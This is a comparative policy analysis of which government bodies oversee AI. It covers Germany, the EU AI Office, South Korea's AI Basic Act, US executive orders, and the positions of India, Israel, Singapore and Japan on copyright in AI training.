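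### Germany chooses an economic regulator

Each member state had to decide who would supervise high-risk AI within its borders. The main candidates were economic regulators, which know markets and products, and data protection authorities, which know how to handle individuals' complaints and are already independent of ministers. In 2024, Novelli and colleagues set out three designs: a new agency, an existing agency, or an expert centre inside an existing agency. They favoured the expert centre for Germany because a new agency would take too long to build, an existing one might consider only its own sector, and the data protection authorities might miss harms that have little to do with privacy.

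Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways, to enforce the AI Act, and created an expert centre inside it. The implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the agency responsible unless another provision names someone else, as several do.

| Where AI is used | Who supervises it |
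|---|---|
| Hiring, education and most other listed uses | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Policing, borders and courts, apart from state bodies | Independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Regulated financial services | Financial regulator, BaFin |
| Products that existing safety laws cover | The authority that already checks the product |
| State governments and their agencies | An authority that each state chooses |
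| Federal tax administration | Bundesnetzagentur, if the Finance Ministry agrees |

The tax provision shows how an economic ministry can protect its own work. If the agency believes that a federal tax office's AI breaks the Act, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before using its enforcement powers. If the two cannot agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case. The ministry in charge of the tax office could therefore end up supervising a case in which the office's software wrongly flagged a taxpayer for investigation.

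For AI used in policing, migration and the courts, the AI Act requires member states to appoint either a data protection authority or an equally independent body as supervisor. Germany met this requirement with a three-member chamber that takes no outside instructions and reports to the Bundestag each year. But its members are also the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur, which has a duty to support AI companies. Data protection authorities would have brought more experience with police databases.

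The same law instructs the agency to advise companies, build networks among them and run at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where developers test products under official guidance. Its president, Klaus Müller, promised that it would protect basic rights and promote innovation, and called it "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem" (Bundesnetzagentur (2026)). Eric Biber's work on American agencies suggests that the agency will put innovation first, because it can count the start-ups it has helped but not the applicants its inspections saved from discrimination. The political signals favour industry too. In a resolution on the law, the Bundestag welcomed the aim of an "innovation-friendly" framework with little bureaucracy. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the industry association Bitkom approved of putting the agency at the centre of a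 network of authorities.

Data protection authorities still have their own power to enforce privacy law, and they assess whether companies in the sandbox comply with it. The agency must also involve them whenever a case touches their field. But this gives them less influence than a joint lead would, because the agency can go ahead despite their objections.

Germany's state governments wanted the agency to be responsible for AI in regulated products too. In the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, asked to delete the provision that left this work with existing authorities. The provision stayed, though states may choose to hand their own supervision to the agency. Neither version put a rights body in charge, so the argument was mostly about which level of government would do the work and pay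 for it.

### Data protection authorities as supervisors

The Netherlands, by contrast, leaned toward its privacy regulator, which has coordinated the oversight of algorithms since 2023. In 2024 the regulator and the country's digital infrastructure inspectorate jointly advised the government to let the privacy regulator supervise most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and education. Product inspectors would keep supervising the goods they already checked. The inspectorate, an economic body, supported giving a rights body the larger share of supervision, perhaps because the inspectorate would keep the technical work that suited it.

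The European Data Protection Supervisor, a rights body, enforces both privacy law and the AI Act within the EU's own institutions. Once the Act's high-risk duties begin, an applicant who thinks the Commission's recruitment software treated her unfairly can complain to that one office about both the software and the handling of her records. An applicant to a private company in Munich would complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about the software and to a data protection authority about her records. The two authorities would then have to share information and might disagree.

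Some of the Commission's supporters would see a drawback in giving privacy regulators more power. The Truth on the Market article argued that the authorities that had stretched privacy law into a "law of everything" would interpret new exemptions narrowly. If that is right, the choice of regulator can change a law's effect as much as an amendment can. An economic regulator could also change a law's effect by interpreting companies' duties too leniently. There is no evidence yet about which type of regulator performs better on high-risk AI, because the duties they would enforce have not taken effect.

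### The AI Office gets wider powers

The Omnibus moved some supervision from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, which already oversaw general-purpose models. The office now has exclusive responsibility for many products built on those models, provided that the same corporate group makes both the model and the product. It supervises a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, for example, but not one that a bank builds on the same model. It also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Other authorities mostly remain responsible for AI in products covered by safety laws, critical infrastructure, policing, courts and financial institutions.

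AI Office officials can enter premises, copy records, seal offices during an inspection and demand access to a system. They can fine a company and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it cooperates. A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the Office can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

An economic body has gained strong enforcement powers through an amendment that its supporters presented as a simplification. Michael Ting's model counts against this arrangement, as it did against keeping Britain's AI Security Institute in the technology department. But the AI Office is in a much stronger position than the Institute, because the Office does not have to negotiate for access. European governments could not easily have given the task to a security body, because national security remains largely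 their responsibility and the EU has no intelligence service.

The AI Office can also impose a heavier fine than German agencies can for the same offence. German law sets a maximum fine of €50,000 for a bank or employer that refuses to explain a high-risk AI decision to the person it affects, and for a public service provider that fails to assess how a system will affect people's rights. The AI Office can fine companies under its supervision for any breach of the AI Act, up to the Act's general limit of €15 million or 3% of turnover. German agencies cannot fine public bodies, although public bodies use much of the software that affects people's rights.

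### What Article 77 gives rights authorities

Article 77 of the AI Act gives national bodies that enforce fundamental rights their own access to evidence, whichever authority supervises AI in their country. These bodies can include equality bodies and data protection authorities. They can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act if they need them for their work. If the documents don't show whether a company broke the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority, the national supervisor, to organise a test of the system. They cannot use Article 77 to fine the company or take its product off the market.

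Article 77 originally let rights authorities directly request documents about the high-risk uses that the Act lists. The Omnibus extended this access to other information that companies or supervisors hold under the Act, but required rights authorities to make their requests through the supervisor. The supervisor must grant access and, where necessary, get the material from the company without undue delay. The data protection bodies had wanted supervisors to act only as administrative contact points, without deciding what a rights authority needed to see. The final text protects rights authorities' independence and preserves any powers they have under other laws to approach a company directly.

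In Germany, a rights authority now has to go through an economic regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, to get evidence about an AI system. Suppose a woman suspects that hiring software marks down applicants who have taken parental leave. She can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must pass the complaint to a rights authority if it also falls within that authority's field. The rights authority then asks the Bundesnetzagentur for the software's technical records. If the Bundesnetzagentur is quick and helpful, this will probably be easier than a dispute with the company's lawyers, because the regulator already knows the company. If it is slow, the rights authority has to press another state agency for the records before it can investigate.

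For now, there may be few technical records on hiring software to request, because the duty to keep them is among those that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027. A supplier that puts a version on sale before then and leaves its design largely unchanged may never have to write them for that version.

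## South Korea's statute and the United States' executive orders

Like the EU, South Korea set out AI companies' duties in a statute. The United States put most of its federal AI policy into an executive order, an instruction to agencies that a president can issue and cancel alone. The American order lasted less than 15 months. The Korean law is still in force, but the government has promised not to fine companies under it until at least January 2027.

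### The Korean law and its ministry

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. The act aims to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, according to Article 1 in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The lead ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, is an economic body. It writes a national AI plan every three years, drafts the decrees that fill in the law's details, investigates companies and houses the country's AI Safety Institute.

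The National AI Strategy Committee, a centre-of-government body that answers to the president, sits above the ministry. Unlike Australia's Office of AI, it has a statutory basis. When it recommends a change to a law, the ministry concerned must draw up a plan to carry it out. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from a Washington technology think tank, objected that this makes the committee a "de facto master regulator" without the expertise of the health or transport ministries.

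The Act regulates three kinds of AI:

- Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so and label what it produces.
- Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the models' risks.
- Companies that offer high-impact AI, Korea's term for high-risk AI, must manage its risks, arrange human supervision and publish how they protect users. The list of uses includes hiring, lending, medical devices, school assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations.

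In the Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) list of articles, these duties on companies take up six out of 46. Many of the others deal with research, start-ups, data centres and other support for industry. Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that legislators advertise the Act as 80% to 90% promotion, and 양 (2025) also judges in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that it leans towards industry.

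That balance and the decision to postpone some disputes probably both helped produce the lopsided vote. In the Assembly's judiciary committee, members disagreed about the law's scope, copyright in training data and the ministry's power to investigate companies. The ministry replied that follow-up laws could deal with such matters, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported. The law therefore put the ministry in charge before settling much of what it would have to do.

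### What the Human Rights Commission asked for

Before the duties began, some legislators wanted to suspend them, and one proposed waiting until January 2029. On 1 September 2025 the National Human Rights Commission urged the Assembly to treat such a bill with caution, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). The Commission was defending duties that an economic ministry had written and would enforce.

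The commission was much more critical of the ministry's draft decree. On 21 December, a day before the consultation closed, it asked for eight changes. Fifteen unions and civil society groups listed them that month in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. The table gives the main ones.

| Subject | Draft decree | Commission's request |
|---|---|---|
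| High-impact uses | Did not spell out the areas covered | Define them, and include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools |
| Applicants, patients and borrowers | No specific protection | Add duties towards the people whom AI affects |
| Defence and national security | Intelligence, defence and police chiefs can designate exempt AI | Restrict exemptions and have the strategy committee review them |
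| Safety duties on large models | Start at 10^26 calculations in training | Start at 10^25 |
| Records on high-impact AI | Keep for five years | Keep for ten years |

The Commission, which prefers the EU's threshold, pointed out that no system in Korea had reached 10^26 calculations. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that the draft also required a model to meet criteria that the minister would publish. The ministry could therefore decide that the safety duty parliament had created applied to hardly anyone.

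The request about applicants concerned a gap in the Act itself. If a company in Busan buys software that ranks job applicants, the law treats the company as the software's user, and its main protections are those the supplier owes the user. The applicant is an "affected person", someone whose rights the system affects although she did not choose it. In an interview with 김 in *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, a digital rights advocate called the exemption of hospitals and companies that use AI directly the law's biggest problem. She also wanted the Commission to help assess AI's effects on rights, so that the science ministry would not do this alone.

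On 24 December the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, and it refused to suspend the duties, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The duties would therefore start, as the Commission wanted, but it got little of what it wanted on their content. Its September letter may not have caused the ministry's refusal, because the ministry had its own reason to defend a law that also gave it programmes to run.

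As with the European data protection bodies, defending an existing duty was easier than extending one. Three days is a short time to weigh eight requests from a statutory commission, so a lead ministry that must consult can evidently still set its own timetable.

### Duties without fines

Industry had asked for more time. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply. Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the ministry gave companies at least a year without investigations or fines, starting when the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The pause also covers orders to correct a breach, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

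The pause on corrective orders matters more than the pause on fines. The Act lets the ministry fine a company directly for failing to disclose AI use or appoint a local representative, but for most of the high-impact duties it can fine a company only for ignoring an order to comply. While orders are paused, a supplier of hiring software that skipped its risk checks in 2026 faces no penalty unless the ministry investigates later. Even then, the maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000.

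The ministry could do all this without asking parliament. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, but the ministry kept the Korean duties in force, so a company that ignores them is still breaking the law. Even so, a Korean company and a German one may behave in much the same way in 2026, since neither expects a penalty. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min made a similar complaint about the ministry's first draft decree in September 2025.

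The ministry's spending plans for 2027 follow the same pattern, with more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won for safety and trust, a 224-fold gap, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Data centres cost far more than inspectors under any policy, so the ratio exaggerates the ministry's bias. It does suggest that safety is a small part of the work of a ministry whose main job is to build an industry.

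### The privacy commission's bargain

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's privacy regulator, pursued its interests through its own statute. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly amended the privacy law to let organisations develop AI with personal data they collected for other purposes. According to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), they may do so where data without names would not be good enough, or where the public interest requires it. They must take extra precautions, disclose the practice in their privacy policies and submit to PIPC's review.

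Suppose a bank wants to use recordings of customers' calls to train a program that detects telephone fraud. Under the old rules, it would normally have to get fresh consent from each customer or disguise the voices, which could ruin the data. A temporary exemption scheme allowed such projects for two to four years at a time. Under the amendment, the bank can use the original recordings if PIPC approves. Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, describes this as a shift from fixed rules to the regulator's judgement.

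PIPC supported the change, and argued that exemptions belonged in the privacy law because industry-promotion laws had not protected people well enough. It gave up part of the consent rule but kept control over the exceptions. That compromise may last longer than a refusal would have, because AI developers would now lose something if the regulator lost its powers. It depends heavily on the regulator's independence, since a lenient chair could approve nearly everything without a change in the law. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation.

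### A statute that keeps changing

The Assembly first amended the AI Basic Act's substance on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. The changes reorganised the strategy committee, supported training for specialists and encouraged public bodies to adopt AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The last of these changes took effect on 21 July 2026. The amendments did not change companies' duties.

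That summer, legislators introduced nine more amendment bills in six weeks, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would spare companies from labelling images in which AI had only corrected the colours. Another would extend the definition of high-impact AI from hiring to the allocation of work among existing staff, and a third would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. The bills came from the governing party, the opposition and a small left-wing party, and they would loosen the law in some areas and extend it in others.

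The ministry's own review has a group of 50 people, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. This resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's rival advocates, except that a single ministry appointed them all. In September a smaller team began turning the discussions into draft articles. Where the panels disagree sharply, officials are considering writing two versions of an article instead of forcing a compromise.

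On 6 November 2026 the strategy committee set the terms for any revision. Ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year parliament. The committee made an exception for dangers to life or basic rights that existing laws can't handle. It also wants to consider a separate law for defence and security, which might either fill the gap that worried the Human Rights Commission or write the exemption into statute.

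By the definitions used here, the Korean Act has been amended with its core kept, and it has been through a change of government. The Assembly adopted it days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, and his opponent Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 election. But Lee's party had voted for the Act, so the new government had no objection to it. The Act has not yet met the condition of practice, because no company has faced enforcement.

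### Four remnants of an American order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave work to all three types of body. It directed the Commerce Department to write testing guidelines and collect reports from developers. Security agencies were to study threats to infrastructure and the risk of biological weapons, and the Justice, Labor and Housing departments were to address discrimination. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The outcomes differed across the order's provisions.

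| Piece | What it rested on | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI and job discrimination | Agency documents explaining older statutes | Withdrawn; statutes unchanged |
| AI Safety Institute | A decision by the Commerce Department | Kept, with a new name and brief |
| Reports on the largest models | The order, using a 1950 defence statute | Ended |
| Rules for federal agencies' own AI | White House memo that a 2020 statute requires | Replaced, with core safeguards kept |

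The guidance was the easiest to remove. In May 2023, before Biden's order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, explained how employers could check whether software rejected some groups too often. Its leaders issued the document without a vote of the commissioners, and the agency removed it from its website in January 2025 under a new acting chair. That month Trump also dismissed two Democratic commissioners, so the EEOC's status as an independent commission gave the guidance little protection. Trump also revoked a 1965 order on equal opportunity, which ended the Labor Department's advice to federal contractors.

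In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to cases based on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group. But Congress wrote that principle into employment law in 1991, and applicants can still sue, though they have lost official guidance and an enforcer willing to pursue such cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a collective action to proceed on the claim that Workday's screening software disadvantages older applicants.

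The AI Safety Institute began work inside the Commerce Department's standards agency after Biden's order, testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards industry standards, national security risks and foreign models. Like Britain's institute, it has lasted without a statute and without imposing duties on companies. Korea's institute has a statutory basis, but it opened before parliament passed the law, so it is hard to credit the statute for its existence.

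The reporting duty had more force. Companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations had to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but did not finish it before the election. If it had, the new administration would have needed to propose a repeal, take comments and defend the repeal against any lawsuit. Because the rule was still only a proposal, revoking the order was enough to end the duty.

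The fourth piece survived less visibly. Biden's budget office had told agencies to test AI that affects people's rights or safety, assess its effects and keep humans in charge of it. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced those instructions but kept testing, impact assessments and human oversight for what it called high-impact AI. It wrote a replacement because a 2020 law required it to issue guidance of some kind. It most likely kept so much of the earlier guidance because agencies themselves need working rules for software they buy.

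### The order against state laws

States had meanwhile passed their own laws. Colorado adopted duties on high-risk AI in 2024, and California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. California's law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 calculations. It restored some of the requirements that a president had ended by signature, and it covers many of the same companies. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials in Seoul saw Korea as the first country with such duties, though California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier.

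On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over them, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's law, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might push models to give false answers. It also called for officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

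The request for a federal law reflects the limits of the order, since a president can't repeal a state statute. Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. The task force can still affect policy by suing, because a state may soften a law to avoid years in court. Colorado's legislature had already postponed its law under industry pressure in August 2025, before the order.

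### What legal form explains

The American reporting duty ended quickly because it rested on an executive order, which a president could revoke with a signature. A Korean president who wanted to end the Basic Act's safety duty would need a vote in the Assembly. This contrast fits Terry Moe's argument about statutes. Legal form explains much less about what companies have to do while a rule is in force. American developers had to report to the government in 2024 even though a president could revoke the order. Korean suppliers must carry out risk checks in 2026, but nobody will enforce the law until 2027 at the earliest.

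The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a statute. The American reversal followed the election of a president who had campaigned on revoking the order, whereas Korea's incoming party had supported the law. If 40% of the Assembly had voted against the Act in 2024 and then won power, the law might already look very different. Biden also used an order, the weaker form, partly because Congress had passed no general AI law, and the lack of agreement in Congress could have caused a statute to fail too.

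The American policies all faced the same election, so it cannot explain why their outcomes differed. Older statutes helped the discrimination claims and the rules for agencies' own use of AI. The safety institute had no such statute but survived because the new administration had a use for it. A policy seems to do best when it has either a statute behind it or the support of the next administration, and the reporting duty had neither once its proposed rule stalled.

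Korea faces a harder test in January 2027, when the minimum grace period ends. The ministry can then begin investigating or extend the pause by another announcement, without any amendment to the Act.

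## Countries where the type of body does not predict its position

A body's type predicts its position less reliably than it can seem, because examples that fit the pattern are easy to find. In South Korea, the science ministry softened the duties on AI companies and the Human Rights Commission asked for stricter ones, much as their mandates would suggest. But in Australia, the industry department, an economic body, proposed the guardrails. Four countries are clearer exceptions on copyright.

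| Country | Body in charge | Type | Position on AI training | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade | Economic | Developers should pay royalties (2025) | Still a proposal |
| Israel | Ministry of Justice | Rights | Existing law mostly permits it (2022) | Opinion stands, untested in court |
| Singapore | Ministry of Law | Rights | Exception that includes commercial use (2021) | In force |
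| Japan | Agency for Cultural Affairs | Rights | Exception that includes commercial use (2018) | In force, with guidance on its limits |

### India's industry department proposes royalties

The Indian department mainly promotes industry, investment and trade, but it also oversees the Copyright Office (Scaria, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, 2026). In April 2025 it formed an eight-member committee to review copyright law. BananaIP's *Government of India Constitutes Committee on AI and Copyright* lists two department officials, a scientist from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, two people from the technology industry association Nasscom, two intellectual property lawyers and a Delhi University professor. The final membership may have differed, because one member complained of being added without consultation and asked the department to find someone with AI expertise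 (Sharma, *Ahead of first meet, key member seeks removal*, 2025).

Technology companies asked the committee for a text and data mining exception, some of them with an opt-out for owners, while the content industry wanted voluntary licensing. The committee's working paper of December 2025 instead proposed letting developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully, with no right for owners to refuse, as BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* explains. Developers would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue from the resulting systems to a single non-profit body, which would pass the money to creators who had registered their works. Developers already earning money from models trained on protected works would also owe royalties.

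The committee thought that voluntary licensing would cost too much to arrange on this scale, that a broad exception could leave creators unprotected and unpaid, and that an opt-out works only if developers are open about what they use. It also wanted start-ups to compete on equal terms, a typical concern of an economic body. In October 2024 the news agency ANI offered OpenAI a licence for US$7.5 million, which few start-ups could pay even one supplier. Under a 1% royalty on revenue, for example, a start-up with revenue of US$200,000 would pay US$2,000 to cover all suppliers, and a developer with revenue of US$20 billion would pay US$200 million.

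The IT ministry, another economic body, supported the plan. Storyboard18's *MeitY backs DPIIT's hybrid framework on use of copyrighted content* (2025) reported that the ministry accepted that developers need wide access to data but said creators should get proportionate compensation. The ministry asked for a minimum revenue threshold, so that young companies would pay nothing at first, and for a transparent way of sharing the money, to avoid disputes.

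According to *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* (Sharma, 2025), most committee members backed the plan, but Nasscom formally dissented on technical, economic and enforcement grounds. It proposed an exception for commercial and non-commercial training, with a machine-readable opt-out for public websites and contract terms to protect everything else. In its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, also preferred an opt-out and argued that the royalty plan would stall innovation and fail creators.

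The department's type also can't explain why its view changed. According to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the plan, the commerce ministry, which includes the department, considered existing law adequate in February 2024 and said that developers needed permission for commercial uses beyond the law's exceptions. Within 22 months the committee proposed taking away the owners' right to refuse.

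### The Delhi court and the overdue second paper

The committee had not settled whether Indian law already allows training AI on copyrighted work. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court gave a provisional answer when he refused ANI's request for an order to stop OpenAI using its articles. The Copyright Act permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". As Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains, the judge found that storing articles for training counts as copying. But he held that a company's closed storage can be private, that research need not be done by humans, and that the use was fair because ANI had shown no lost revenue.

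He also said that licences from multiple sources would make it "economically unviable" to develop a language model, Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The committee had used the same argument to support a single blanket licence, but developers would pay under its plan, while OpenAI owes nothing for now under the ruling.

The ruling does not decide the case, and it does not cover pirated copies or material taken from behind a paywall. ANI appealed, and the court listed the next hearing for 5 December 2026 (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). If the judges uphold the ruling, developers would have strong reason to fight the royalty, because it would charge them for something they can already do for free. If the judges overturn it, developers might welcome a royalty that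 spares them from negotiating with every copyright owner.

The department has not acted since its consultation, which it extended to 6 February 2026. In December 2025 an official said a second paper, on whether copyright covers AI-generated work, would follow in about two months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the paper was still not ready and the committee had fallen silent. India therefore has a proposal from an economic body, a contrary provisional ruling and an unchanged copyright statute.

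### Israel's justice ministry reads the law generously

The office in Israel's Ministry of Justice that advises the government on legal questions and helps draft its laws concluded in December 2022 that copyright law generally permits machine learning, apart from exceptional cases. Herzog's *Ministry of Justice Opinion on the Use of Copyrighted Works* (2023) identifies the three grounds as fair use, incidental use and transient use. Transient use covers temporary copies, so it can help a developer who deletes the training data afterwards. The opinion deals only with training, so a model that reproduces a novelist's chapter could still infringe her copyright.

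Most of the ministry's reasoning came from the United States, because Israel's fair use clause follows the American one. Band, an American copyright lawyer, notes that the ministry relied on *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which an American court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool. The ministry considered building a training database to be study and research, and "transformative", meaning that it uses works for a new purpose. The main exception it saw was training only on one author's works in order to compete with that author.

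Israel's justice ministry was asked what existing law allows rather than what creators deserve, which may explain why it did not side with rights owners as a justice ministry might be expected to. It also worked closely with an economic body. A year later, its Economic Law Department and the Ministry of Innovation jointly published a national AI policy that aimed to foster responsible innovation by companies, according to DataGuidance's *Israel*.

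The opinion came out days before a new government took office, and that government left it in place. However, it does not bind judges, and no judge has yet had to consider it. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports no Israeli rulings or pending lawsuits on AI and copyright. The opinion's survival so far is therefore weak evidence of how it would hold up in a dispute.

### Singapore's exception and the reasons for it

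Singapore's Ministry of Law is responsible for intellectual property policy as well as the legal system. In *Second Reading Speech By Second Minister For Law, Mr Edwin Tong SC*, Tong (2021) introduced a new copyright bill and described the law's task as striking "a fair balance" between owners and users. The bill added rights for creators but also let people copy works for computational data analysis, including for profit, without asking each owner. The user must have lawful access, so a developer can't get around a paywall.

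Tong gave two reasons for the exception. It would help Singapore's AI and technology sectors, and it would not hurt owners, because the analysis treats works as data points and makes no use of their expressive nature. The second reason is less convincing now. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) points out that the Act does not limit the exception to such analysis, and that analysing a text can involve recording the word choice and word order through which an author expresses ideas. A model that has learned these patterns can produce prose that competes with the author's own.

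Owners can't opt out by contract either. If a publisher sells a database subscription that bans computational analysis, the ban is void. The SIIA (2024), an American trade association whose members license information for AI models, objected to this rule and to a proposed exemption that would let users bypass technical locks. It accepted that the exception itself was already law.

The Academy held a roundtable with owners and developers in August 2025 on whether a law from before ChatGPT was still adequate. It chose not to reopen the policy but recommended two small changes. One would let a company send copies to a contractor for analysis. The other would deny the exception to anyone who got access by breaking a valid contract term.

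The exception has been in force since November 2021 and has outlasted a change of prime minister. But that is a fairly easy test of its durability, because the same party has governed throughout and Tong himself became Minister for Law in 2025.

### Japan's culture agency and the limits it added later

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs promotes the arts, protects cultural heritage and administers copyright, so it is a very clear example of a rights body. Yet in 2018 it steered one of the world's broadest copyright exceptions through parliament. Japan had allowed copying for computer analysis since 2010, and the new law extended this to any use that isn't meant for someone to enjoy the work.

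The agency reasoned that people pay for a novel to read it, and that copyright protects the author's income from those readers. A computer that counts the words in a novel takes no readers away, so the agency saw little harm in allowing it. The government also wanted to help companies that used big data and AI.

Image generators made that reasoning harder to apply, since people do enjoy what they produce. In March 2024 the agency issued guidance on the limits of the exception. A developer who trains a model on one manga artist's drawings so that it will reproduce recognisable parts of them intends people to enjoy the artist's expression, and so needs permission. Training a general model on millions of pictures usually remains lawful. The agency also said that bypassing a website's block on crawlers may fall outside the exception if the owner seems likely to sell the content as data for analysis,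 and it warned developers against knowingly collecting from pirate sites.

The guidance doesn't bind courts or change the statute. The exception has survived at least four changes of prime minister, all within governments led by the same party. In effect, the agency has responded to creators' complaints by interpreting its own rule more carefully, which was much easier than asking parliament to repeal it.

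### Legal tradition, creative industries, timing and membership

Legal tradition explains how countries made these decisions better than what they decided. Israel had an open-ended fair use clause, so officials could permit training by writing an opinion, while Japan had no such clause and needed a statute. But Britain, Australia and India all inherited narrower fair dealing rules and reached different positions. Britain excuses only non-commercial research, Australia's Attorney-General insisted on permission, and an Indian judge found that commercial training was probably lawful.

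The size of a country's creative industries does not predict these positions any better than the type of body does. Singapore and Israel have small creative industries, so fewer rights owners might have objected to a permissive rule. But Japan also adopted one, although it has one of the world's largest music markets and exports manga and anime worldwide. India's film industry and publishers may help explain why the committee insisted on payment, but similar pressure did not stop Japan from adopting its rule.

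Timing predicts the position in more of these cases than the type of body does. Japan and Singapore legislated before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and Israel's ministry published its opinion within weeks of the release, probably too soon for creators to have organised. Britain's Conservative government also chose a broad commercial exception before ChatGPT and abandoned it afterwards. Australia's Attorney-General and India's committee took their positions later, when authors and newspapers were already suing developers. Illustrators had little reason to write to a ministry about computational analysis in 2018, but by 2025 they could see AI-generated pictures in their own style.

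Timing can't be the whole explanation, since Britain's Labour government still preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out in December 2024. It also doesn't explain why Japan and Singapore kept their exceptions. The legal form probably mattered more there, because copyright owners who wanted a change had to persuade a government to amend a statute that developers already relied on.

Most members of the Indian committee voted for royalties, which most observers would not have predicted from its membership. Two of its eight original members came from the technology industry, and none represented a creators' organisation. The lawyers and the professor may have decided the outcome. A committee with two creators on it might have defended the right to refuse, which this one gave up, but a single committee can't show how much its membership mattered.

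### How far the labels help in forecasting

This section includes these four countries because they contradict the pattern, so they can't be used to estimate how often a body's type fails to predict its position. They do show that type alone is a poor basis for predicting what a ministry will say about copyright. Knowing that officials tend to share their department's outlook would not have helped, because a law ministry that balances owners against users has a different outlook from a creators' advocate.

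The type of body predicts its position better for independent authorities with one main duty. The human rights commissions of Australia and South Korea and the EU's data protection bodies all asked for stricter protection than their governments were offering. These authorities hear complaints from the public and aren't responsible for economic growth. South Korea's privacy commission is a partial exception, since it agreed to weaken the consent rule in return for control over the exemptions.

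A ministry's duties on the particular question, and who would complain to it about the answer, are a more useful guide to its position than its type. India's industry department is also responsible for copyright, and publishers and film producers are industries too. A royalty on worldwide revenue would bring them money, much of it from foreign developers, while a revenue threshold would spare Indian start-ups. An economic body that looks after both the sellers and the local buyers of data has good reason to like that arrangement. Australia's Productivity Commission, which has no such clients, considered what copyright costs the whole economy and advised waiting.

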